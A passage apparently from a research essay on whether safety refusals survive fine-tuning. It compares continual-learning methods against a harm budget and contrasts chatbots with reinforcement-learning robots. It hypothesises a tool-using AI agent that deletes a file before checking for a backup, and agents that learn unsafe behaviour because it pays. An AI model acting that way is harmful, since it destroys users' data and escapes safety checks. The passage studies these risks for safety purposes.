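Suppose a chatbot gets ten harmful requests a day, and its operator accepts an average of one harmful answer every ten days. The attack success rate must then be at most 1%. If real requests resembled the test requests, DER would meet this limit after each of Alssum and colleagues' three tasks, while EWC and LwF would exceed it every time. But the limit doesn't account for severity, and a few very serious harmful answers could matter more than all the others combined.

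Users decide how many harmful requests a chatbot gets, so fine-tuning can't change that number much. But a robot's policy affects how often the robot meets a hazard, as in the earlier example of the arm's shorter path past the mug. A high refusal rate after fine-tuning is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that a robot would stay within a cost limit after learning new tasks.

The new tasks also give the models fairly little incentive to stop refusing. Training on maths problems doesn't reward a model for answering harmful requests, whereas Josifovski and colleagues' robot arm could earn more reward by running into its joint limits. The models also learn by imitating example answers, so they don't discover through exploration that unsafe behaviour can earn more reward, as a reinforcement-learning agent might.

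Language models are also a favourable case for behaviour penalties because anyone can collect harmful requests and use them as anchor states, without needing a cost critic to find the hazards.

This advantage would shrink for a model that uses tools over many steps. Each command might look harmless by itself, but the damage might depend on the order of the commands, as when the model deletes a file before checking that a backup exists. A store of harmful requests and refusals would not include that situation, so a penalty computed on those requests could preserve every refusal and still fail to prevent the deletion.
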